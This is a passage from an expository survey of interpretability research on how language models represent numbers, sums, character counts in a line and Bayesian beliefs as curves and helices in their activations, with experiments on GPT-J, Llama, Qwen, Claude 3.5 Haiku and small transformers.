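2. A few attention heads, the separate units within each attention part, copy both helices to the last token. Most of them are in layers 9 to 14.
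3. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$.
4. The MLPs of layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, turn that helix into logits.

Twenty of the 448 attention heads reproduced 84 per cent of the full set's effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs reproduced 95 per cent. With all but 1 per cent of the neurons held at their averages, GPT-J still solved 80 per cent of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the remaining 1 per cent with waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

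These figures support the first, second and fourth steps better than the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helices for $a$ and $b$ in the input to the MLPs and the helix for $a+b$ in the output. They suspect that the MLPs use the cosine identity, but they could not isolate the multiplication it requires. Small transformers can also learn modular addition by another method, called the Pizza algorithm, so circles in the input and output don't prove that the model performs a rotation. The helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B than of the other two models.

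### Digits or remainders

When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers and gets the answer wrong, the error is usually a multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, took this as a sign that the model doesn't store a number as one magnitude, because noise in a magnitude would mostly produce near misses.

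Circular probes, one trained for each digit, recovered every base-10 digit of 91 per cent of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. They recovered 67 and 72 per cent of the numbers in base 5, and no more than 16 per cent in any other base. Reading the whole number from a single large circle almost never worked.

In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Levy and Geva also moved the activation to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should shift that digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An intervention along a straight line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. So the circles affect the output, but the model must also rely on something else.

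It is hard to distinguish a circle for each digit from a circle for each remainder with probes. The units digit is the remainder after division by 10, so its two circles are the same. A probe can also read the tens digit from a circle of period 100, where a number with tens digit $t$ and units digit $u$ lies at $36t+3.6u$ degrees. Rotating the circle back by 16.2 degrees puts every number closer to the mark for its own tens digit, at $36t$ degrees, than to the mark for any other.

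The two schemes do differ on carries. With one circle per digit, adding 6 and 8 means carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. With remainders, each circle adds independently, so there is no carry. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B did not need the carry plane that Sutter and colleagues deleted.

### Locating the sum

Feucht and colleagues compared plain addition in Llama-3.1-8B with three calendar tasks, which use months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. The number to be added can be as large as two full cycles, so the month questions include "twenty months after October".

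They first copied whole activations between prompts and found that the number to be added reaches the last token by layer 15, and the starting day, month or hour at about layer 18. Then, for each task separately, they used distributed alignment search to look for small subspaces at the last token that hold the starting value, the number to be added or the answer.

Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either input of a calendar question gave the predicted answer in 93 to 99 per cent of test cases. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked in 85 per cent of month questions and in more than 94 per cent of the other two tasks. This suggests that the model combines the two inputs mostly in this one MLP. Plain addition showed the same shift at the same MLP, but its two inputs were harder to separate,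 and swapping them succeeded in only 62 and 64 per cent of cases.

Tasks with the same timing could still use different calculations, so the researchers copied activations between tasks. Activations from month questions made the model complete plain sums with the hidden total, or with that total plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. In the other direction, an activation from "6+8=" should make the model answer any month question with February. Copying in this direction produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, it did so about as often as Llama answers ordinary questions correctly.

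Totals copied from weekday questions came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. In a separate steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for these numberings and don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. But the two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10. For weekdays, the researchers steered circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and 0 and 10 are the same point on each of these circles.

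Feucht and colleagues tested the circles directly in that steering experiment. They trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine for each period, then used the probes' directions to change the total in calendar questions. "Four months after March" has a total of 7, so setting every circle to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all prompts, the most probable answer followed the target. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the effect was uneven, mostly failing on "three months after January" and mostly working on "seven months after January". Goodfire calls the story incomplete for this reason. Activations so far outside the model's normal range may also have effects of their own, so the copying experiments are better evidence that the sum exists than the steering is.

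### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues looked for those in the layer 18 MLP whose output points largely into the subspace that holds the result of a plain sum. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP's neurons, passed a threshold that the researchers chose by eye. By the same threshold, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these are among the 28 except for one of the hours neurons.

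They then set neurons to zero. The calendar rows below cover numbers within one cycle, such as one to twelve months.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 left in that MLP | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

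Removing the rest of the MLP barely affects accuracy on weekday and month questions. In plain addition, most of the new errors came from pairs of large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Accuracy without the 28 neurons is also far above chance. The model still answers half of the hour questions correctly, so other parts of it must be able to do some of the addition.

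The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and their multiplication may supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two weighted sums of the activation, applies a non-linear function to one, and multiplies the results. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 receive the starting hour mainly through one sum and the number of hours to add mainly through the other. In one neuron with period 5, the first sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second sum responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5.

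Each neuron then adds a vector in the plane of its circle, with a fixed direction and a length that depends on how strongly the neuron responds. The vectors from the six neurons of period 5 add up to one that points roughly at the right remainder, though no single neuron gives the answer. This is close to what the cosine identity requires, since the identity is also a sum of products. On plain addition, however, the match is loose, because both weighted sums in each of the 28 neurons depend on both numbers.

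### What the month circle suggested

Llama represents the starting month and the answer on rings. Small networks trained on modular addition calculate with such rings, so the natural guess was that Llama adds six months to August by starting at August and turning halfway round the ring.

But the variable that connects the two rings never appears in the answers. In the month questions, it runs from 2 to 36, and its circles have periods that come from decimal notation rather than the calendar.

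The model's mistakes gave a warning that needs no access to activations.

| Task | Correct when the total stays within one cycle | Correct when it goes beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

A model that adds first has a harder calculation for four months after November than for four months after January, whereas the two would be equally hard for a model that moved around a ring of months. The November total is 15, which is not the number of any month, so the model needs a further step to get to March. Accuracy on months falls to 68 per cent for totals from 13 to 24, and to 31 per cent for higher totals.

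Many of these errors happen after the addition. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions that Llama had got wrong into plain sums, the model produced the correct total 63 per cent of the time. It can compute 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to convert it to June. They don't explain how the model gets from a total to a month, and leave that to future work. They also tested only forward addition. A question such as "What month is four months before July?" might use the same neurons or quite different ones.

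### Carries in long sums

Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so it can answer a small sum in one step. Other models write one digit per token from left to right, so they must compute each carry before writing the columns that produce it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, computes these carries when it adds three ten-digit numbers.

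They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right of the current one, the potential is

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so $\Phi=1.4+0.11=1.51$. The carry is the whole part of $\Phi$, which is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so with the carry the digit is 6, which matches the correct answer, 651.

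If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ is slightly off, it will carry the wrong amount only when the true value is close to a whole number. Let $\delta$ be the fractional part of $\Phi$, and suppose that the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of a wrong carry is then

$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

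where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The best fit for Qwen3-4B was $\sigma\approx0.05$. At 1.51 the predicted error rate is practically zero, at 1.90 it is about 2 per cent, and at 1.96 it is 21 per cent.

The observed rate of off-by-one errors did rise near whole numbers and fall between them, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 for the fitted curve. At the digit position Wen and colleagues examined most closely, 657 of 705 errors were off by one. When the model had five numbers to add instead of three, $\sigma$ grew to about 0.25, large enough to cause errors even halfway between two whole numbers. The pattern also agrees with Levy and Geva's observations, because an off-by-one error in the tens digit makes the whole answer off by ten.

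The error curve doesn't show where the imprecision comes from. A model that used only the next column or two and guessed the rest would also fail mainly near whole numbers, because the remaining columns decide the carry only there. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a narrow look-ahead, but their fit doesn't distinguish it from random noise.

Their steering experiment adds little evidence. They moved activations in the last layer along the line from the average for a correct 4 with a carry of 1 to the average for a correct 5 with a carry of 2. In the four examples they describe in detail, the digits whose potential was close to 2 switched after a smaller push than the others. But the last layer is so close to the output that this line also leads from the token "4" to the token "5", so moving along it would change the digit whether or not the model represents a carry.

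Wen and colleagues tested whether wrong digits come from errors in the column sum or in the carry. They trained one probe to read the sum of the current column and another to read the carry potential, then recalculated each digit from the two readings. The recalculated digit was right 86.7 per cent of the time, about as often as the model's own. Replacing the carry probe's reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0 per cent, while replacing the sum probe's reading with the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 per cent. The column sum seems to be mostly intact in the last layer even when the digit is wrong, and the carry is less reliable.

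### Other models

There is evidence that several models represent numbers on circles, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama. Errors that cluster near a carry also appear in Qwen3-8B and in Google's Gemma-3-4B, where the formula fits a little less well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.7. In a small transformer trained only on addition, these errors appear early in training. By the end, its activations for different digits have separated into isolated clusters.

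The evidence that models use ordinary addition to answer calendar questions is much narrower. Feucht and colleagues studied this only in Llama-3.1-8B and say that one can't assume other models use the same mechanism. Within Llama, the mechanism isn't tied to one wording. When they rephrased the month question as one about a birthday, Llama answered 51 per cent correctly, and setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered this to 34 per cent. Models that split numbers into digits would at least need extra steps to assemble a total such as 14, and they might be less likely to compute that total when answering a question about months.

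## The count of characters in a line of text

A running count has to change with every token, unlike the sum in a calendar question. The best-studied example is the number of characters in a line, which a model must track to continue text with a fixed line width, such as source code, old emails or scanned court rulings. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line.

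Researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places. A person can see the margin, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has.

### Four hidden quantities

Suppose the Gettysburg Address follows several other lines wrapped at 40 characters. Its first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", and the next word is "fathers".

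| Latent variable | Value |
|---|---|
| Characters so far | 34 |
| Line width | 40 |
| Characters remaining | 6 |
| Length of the next word, with the space before it | 8 |

The word doesn't fit, so the model should output a line break. None of the four numbers appears in the text or in the answer.

The model has to infer the line width from earlier lines. Each line fits within the width but would have exceeded it if the next word had been added. If the speech came first, its opening line would show only that the width is between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, so the width must be 40 or 41. The fourth has 37, and the next word, "men", would have fitted if the width were 41, so the width is 40. Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how Haiku combines this evidence. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

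Haiku also represents how much room was left when a line ended. This helps it predict the first word of the next line, which must have been too long to fit in that space.

### How the count builds up

Most of the counting happens in attention heads in layers 0 and 1, the first two. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

At the start of a line, a typical counting head puts all its attention on the previous line break. After a certain number of tokens, the attention begins to spread to the most recent tokens. The share that remains on the line break therefore gives a rough token count. The head's output corresponds to this count times the average token length, about four characters, with a correction for whether the tokens it attends to are long or short.

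If each word in the example is one token, seven tokens at four characters each give an estimate of 28 characters. The tokens average almost five characters including their spaces, so the correction should raise the estimate towards 34.

One head in layer 0 attends to the line break for about four tokens. During that time, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and opposes counts of 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, its output favours a count of about 40, or less if the recent tokens are short. Other heads switch earlier or later in the line. Each layer 0 head adds a vector along roughly one direction, and the sum of these vectors traces a curve as the line gets longer.

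The heads in layer 1 work in much the same way, but they can also use the estimate from layer 0. The five main heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. In the first three components the averages form a twisting curve like a helix, and in the next three the curve twists in a more complicated way. A linear probe still read the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, for the same reason that a probe can read a year from a strongly curved line.

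The researchers first noticed the count in the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its ten million features each respond to a particular stretch of the line. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active together, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The stretches get longer further along the line. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

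A simplified example shows what the model gains from a curve. Suppose the model has to place 150 counts within a distance of one from the origin. It could space them evenly along a line or around one circle. It could also use three equal circles, going around the first once, the second twice and the third three times over the range of counts, or give each count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

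| Layout | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Distance between counts ten apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| Three circles | 6 | 0.090 | 0.86 |
| One direction per count | 150 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Along a single direction, neighbouring counts are so close that a little noise would confuse them. Spacing the counts further apart along that direction would require very large activations for high counts, and the rescaling before each part of a layer removes most differences in the activations' lengths. The six-dimensional curve puts neighbouring counts almost seven times as far apart as the single direction does.

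Giving each count its own direction separates neighbouring counts best, but it uses 150 dimensions for a quantity that matters only in certain kinds of text. It also loses the order of the counts, since 34 is as far from 35 as from 134. The order matters because the count is imprecise. Probes trained after layer 1 were typically off by five characters, which would often change the decision in the example, though the count becomes more precise over the next few layers. On a curve, a small error in the count gives a similar activation.

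Fitting many counts into a few dimensions makes the curve that represents them ripple. Text statistics produce similar ripples in the curve that represents years. As the difference between two counts grows, the similarity of their activations falls below zero and then rises again slightly. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing.

### Finding the margin by rotation

To find the remaining space, the model has to compare the count with the line width. Haiku represents the width on a second curve, at line-break tokens. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads make the comparison.

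An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token. It attends most to the token whose key has the largest dot product with the query. Suppose that the query holds the count $i$ and the key holds the width $k$, both as positions on a circle of period $T$. If the head's learned matrices rotate the count forward by $\epsilon$ characters, the dot product is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(k-i-\epsilon)}{T}$$

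The head responds most strongly when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain in the line. With $\epsilon=6$, its response peaks at a count of 34 in a line of width 40, and is equally strong at a count of 84 in a line of width 90. The same head can therefore detect the margin at any width.

If each variable had a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to $i\times k$, which has no peak near the margin. At a count of 34, $i\times k$ is 1,360 for a width of 40 and 3,400 for a width of 100, even though the second line has far more room left.

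The rotation works if the curve consists of waves, because one matrix can then turn each wave by the right angle and so move every count along the curve by the same number of characters. Most bent curves don't allow this. Haiku's curve nearly does, because waves explain at most 10 per cent less of its variation than the same number of principal components do.

The model's weights support this account. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and they match best when the two numbers are equal. After a boundary head's matrices transform these directions, the similarity is close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. Another randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

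One boundary head isn't enough to distinguish all the distances near the margin, because its output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different offset, and their outputs change most over different ranges. The sum of their outputs traces a curve that does separate these distances. Two dimensions capture 92 per cent of the curve's variation.

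### Whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, some features respond as the line nears the margin, whatever the next word is. Features in later layers also depend on the likely next word. Some activate when it is too long for the line and make a line break more probable. Others activate when it just fits and make a break less probable.

About 90 per cent of the way through, the remaining space $i$ and the word length $j$ lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each follows a gentle curve. If the curves were straight lines along directions $u$ and $v$, the activation would contain $i\,u+j\,v$, and the word would fit whenever

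$$i-j\ge0$$

The points where $i=j$ form a flat boundary, so a single weighted sum can make the decision. In the example, $6-8=-2$, and the activation falls on the side for a line break. If both numbers lay along the same direction, the activation would represent only their sum, and an 8-character word with 6 characters left would give the same activation as a 6-character word with 8 left.

The researchers fitted such a boundary to averages and tested it on real text. Given a place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranks the two correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku predicts a different word from the one that follows.

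Whether Haiku predicts a line break depends on one expected word. Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. They found no sign that the model gives the line break the combined probability of all the words that are too long to fit.

### Changing the count

The main test prompt had an implied line width of 50 characters and ended in "also called", 42 characters into the line, so the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count at the last two tokens, in three early layers, by subtracting the average activation for the original count and adding the average for another count, the same kind of shift as in the tests of the weekday ring in layer 2. Changing only the six dimensions of the count was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Changing only the two dimensions of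 the estimate of the remaining space was also enough. Deleting either subspace made predictions much worse where the text had a line break but hardly changed them elsewhere. The paper presents these effects mostly as graphs.

The swap doesn't fully separate characters from tokens, because a position 30 characters into a line also tends to have fewer tokens before it than one 42 characters in. The evidence that Haiku counts characters comes more from the corrections for token length and from how accurately it places line breaks.

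The researchers also tested their account of the counting heads with ordinary text. Some of these heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, attend to the string "@@" in listings of changes to source code, where it marks the start of a line's content. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to it as well, and Haiku no longer favoured the line break as it had.

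They then tried 180 different two-character strings in the same places. Without an insertion, the line break had a probability of 0.79. Most strings lowered it moderately, and the line break usually remained the most probable token. A few, including ">>", "}}" and "@@", lowered it a lot, and most of these look like code or separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to reduce the probability more.

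The effect also appeared when Haiku was asked which of two texts was shorter. It seemed to measure a text containing "@@" from that string onwards. These tests change only the text, so they avoid the problem of unnatural activations. But all 180 strings were tested in a single prompt, and the link with attention is a correlation.

### The complexity tax

Before identifying these four variables, the researchers tried using only probes and swaps. They made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not separated the line width from the character count or expected the width to appear only at line breaks. They learned where to look from the crosscoder's features, but dozens of these seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. The features' roles became clear only when the team plotted them against known counts in artificially wrapped text.

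Described with features alone, the comparison between character count and line width would be a long list of interactions between the ten features that cover the count and the others that cover the width. When each variable is described as a curve, the same comparison takes one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty of the first description a complexity tax. Their way of avoiding it requires a variable that researchers can name and measure, and it takes a lot of their time. They would like methods that find such curves automatically.

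Even for this task, the account covers only one model and doesn't explain how Haiku handles uncertainty about the count, documents whose width changes, or several likely next words of different lengths. The flat boundary also explains only part of the decision, because a word may consist of several tokens.

### Counting in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the work on open models, using web pages wrapped at 150 characters.

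| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best $R^2$ of a linear probe for the count | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |

Size alone doesn't explain why some models predict line breaks better than others. The largest GPT-2 does much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, perhaps because their training data contained different amounts of wrapped text. A count that the probe can read isn't enough for good predictions either. The probe reads it about equally well from both Pythia models, but the larger one predicts far more of the breaks.

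In most of the models, three principal components captured over 90 per cent of the variation between counts, and the centroids formed a helix. The probes worked best at later layers than they did in Haiku. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the helix makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the test lines. The match may result from the test itself, because the slowest waves in such data stretch to fit whatever range the researchers sample. Repeating the analysis at another width would show whether it does. T-Tech did not intervene on the models to test whether they use the count.

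In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) deleted the three dimensions of the helix in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. This made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect.

They also trained two versions of the model, each by adding a small adjustment to its weights. One version learned from the correct line breaks. The other never received them and learned only to move its layer 5 activations towards an ideal helix.

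| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error of a line break, in characters | Fit to the ideal helix ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix almost halved the error, which is good evidence that the helix matters for this task. But the version with the most accurate line breaks has a helix only slightly cleaner than the original's, so an imprecise count can't be the model's main problem. The two trained versions differ most when the prompt has only a few earlier lines, and are within about 0.4 characters of each other after five or more. Training on line breaks may therefore also improve the model's estimate of the line width.

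Copying the helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. On month questions, training on ideal circles for the two inputs raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent for totals of up to 96, but copying only the improved circles into the original model raised it to 37.3 per cent. In both tasks, training towards the ideal shape must also have changed something outside the dimensions it targeted.

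A similar rotation occurs in a larger open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the sentence, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

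The same heads respond when the model must infer the length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be the same length. It stores that length at the character that closes each string. When the researchers replaced the activations at those characters with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the predicted length of the third string changed to match the shorter strings. The target length and the current position lie on two curves, and in two of the three heads they match best when the position is close to the target.

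Dunefsky and colleagues also searched ordinary text for places where the output of these heads resembled their output near the end of a sentence. They found them near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, lines of haiku and cells in text tables. They picked these examples by hand from the strongest responses and did not test whether the heads control where each sequence ends. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku paper, so these findings are not fully independent confirmation of that paper's results.

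## Beliefs about what produced the text

A line's text determines how many characters it has, but the text of an unsigned review can leave it uncertain who wrote it. The writer may be a customer or a competitor, and the two would probably write different things next. To predict the next words well, a model needs a belief that assigns some probability to each possibility.

### Three coins

Suppose someone tosses one of three coins, which land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A belief about which coin it is consists of three probabilities, one for each coin. The predicted chance of heads is the average of the coins' chances of heads, weighted by those probabilities.

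If the coin came from a bag that held only the first and third coins, the belief is (0.5, 0, 0.5), and heads has probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the coin is certainly the middle one, the belief is (0, 1, 0), and heads again has probability 0.5. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's probability by its chance of heads, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Belief before the toss | Chance of heads | Belief after one head | Chance of another head |
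|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.68 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |

The two beliefs give the same prediction now but different predictions after the same new evidence. The belief is therefore a latent variable that cannot be determined from the current output. A model that stored only its current prediction, 0.5, could not compute what to predict after the next toss.

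This doesn't depend on the special bag. An observer who starts with all three coins equally likely gives heads a probability of 0.5 before any toss, and 0.5 again after ten heads and ten tails. By then the observer is about 98 per cent sure that the coin is the middle one. A head on the first toss would have raised the prediction to 0.62, but a head after those twenty tosses raises it only to 0.504.

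The possible beliefs about three coins form a triangle, or simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one coin. The beliefs that give heads a probability of 0.5 lie on a straight line from the middle coin's corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. The prediction determines which line a belief is on, but not its position on that line.

### A fractal in the activations

The coin stays the same, whereas the causes of a text can change as it goes on. A hidden Markov model describes such a process. It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of such processes and looked for the beliefs in their activations. The correct belief after each token $x$ follows from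 the update rule

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief, written as a row vector, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The vector $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of $x$. For the coins, $T^{(\text{heads})}$ has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

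The main process, Mess3, has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 90 per cent and moves to each of the others with probability 5 per cent. It then emits that state's letter with probability 85 per cent and each other letter with probability 7.5 per cent. After a single A, the belief about the current state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first number to 0.97, while a B changes the belief to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

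These beliefs form a fractal when plotted for all possible strings. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next letter does the same to the copies, so the pattern repeats at ever smaller scales.

The transformers had four layers and 64 numbers in each activation, and were trained only to predict the next letter. Shai and colleagues collected the final-layer activations for every possible input of up to ten letters and fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The resulting points closely matched the predicted fractal. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also reproduced the shape on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artifact of the regression.

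However, Mess3 can't show whether a model keeps the part of a belief that can't be recovered from its next-letter predictions. In this process the next-letter probabilities determine the belief, so the fractal may only reflect the model's predictions.

Another process in the same study has a hidden part. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they were equal and 1 if they differed, and starts again. After the first random bit, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the model must retain the first to predict the third. It must also infer where each group of three begins. An ideal observer can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

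The regression recovered these beliefs too. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The activations therefore distinguish between past sequences that give the same next-bit prediction.

The regression recovered the full belief only when it received the activations of all layers together. The final layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next bit, but no other single layer contained the full belief either. Each part of a transformer reads the residual stream at one layer, so the regression may have assembled a belief that the model only represents in pieces across layers. The task also doesn't require a linear representation of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves it perfectly without one.

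### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

The update rule computes each belief from the one before, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 deal with this. Attention starts from the belief an observer would have without any evidence and adds a separate correction for each token:

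$$P(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-P(S_d)\big]$$

where $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Older tokens count for less, because the state may have changed since. If the process moves to each other state with probability $x$, a correction shrinks by a factor of $1-3x$ at every step. For $x=0.15$ the factor is 0.55, and the attention weights in the trained model fell off at about this rate, almost regardless of which letters they applied to.

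In that experiment, each letter matched the hidden state 60 per cent of the time. The formula and Bayes' rule then give these probabilities for state A:

| Letters so far | Sum of corrections | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| AAA | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| a long run of A | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The sum overshoots because each letter's contribution is calculated as if that letter were the only evidence. Between the attention part and the MLP, the activations form a fractal that matches the formula but not the true beliefs. The MLP then stretches and compresses this shape into the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for that last step.

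Their account also predicts when a single attention head will fail. If $x$ is above one third, the factor is negative, so a token should count for a state at one step and against it at the next. A single head can't do this because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and predicted less well. Those with two heads learned the full pattern, with one head adding and the other subtracting. This strongly supports the account, though only in small networks and for one family of processes.

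### Several causes at once

The words of a text depend on many causes at once, such as its author, language, topic and tone. If there are five causes with three possible values each, a belief over all combinations takes $3^5-1=242$ numbers. Five separate beliefs, one for each cause, take only $5\times2=10$, and they lose no information if the causes remain independent after the observer has seen the tokens.

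In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five such processes into one stream with 432 different tokens. A token's number does not show that it has five parts. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. Separate beliefs about each process would need 10 dimensions to capture that much, and a joint belief about all five would need 135. Each process had about two dimensions of its own, nearly perpendicular to those of the others. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the complete joint belief, but models with 480 gave similar results.

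The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, and keeping them separate loses information. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more.

This makes it plausible that language models also keep separate beliefs about separate causes, since a joint belief would quickly become too large for any model to represent. But in these processes, as in Mess3, each belief gives a different distribution over the next output. So the experiment shows how a model arranges several predictions, but doesn't test whether it represents information in a belief that the next-output distribution doesn't reveal.

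### A mean and a spread in Llama

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, instead of a specially trained network. They gave it lists such as "533,460,689,432", with every number drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each of these numbers is a single token for Llama, so the probabilities it outputs after a comma can be compared directly with the true distribution.

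After about 100 numbers, the two were close. A hundred samples are too few to trace out a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, so the model must already tend towards such curves.

Sarfati and colleagues varied $\mu$ from 300 to 700 with $\sigma$ fixed at 100, and $\sigma$ from 20 to 200 with $\mu$ fixed at 500. Late in the model, the activations formed two smooth, strongly bent curves. Activations in other Llama models and in the OLMo and LFM families formed similar curves.

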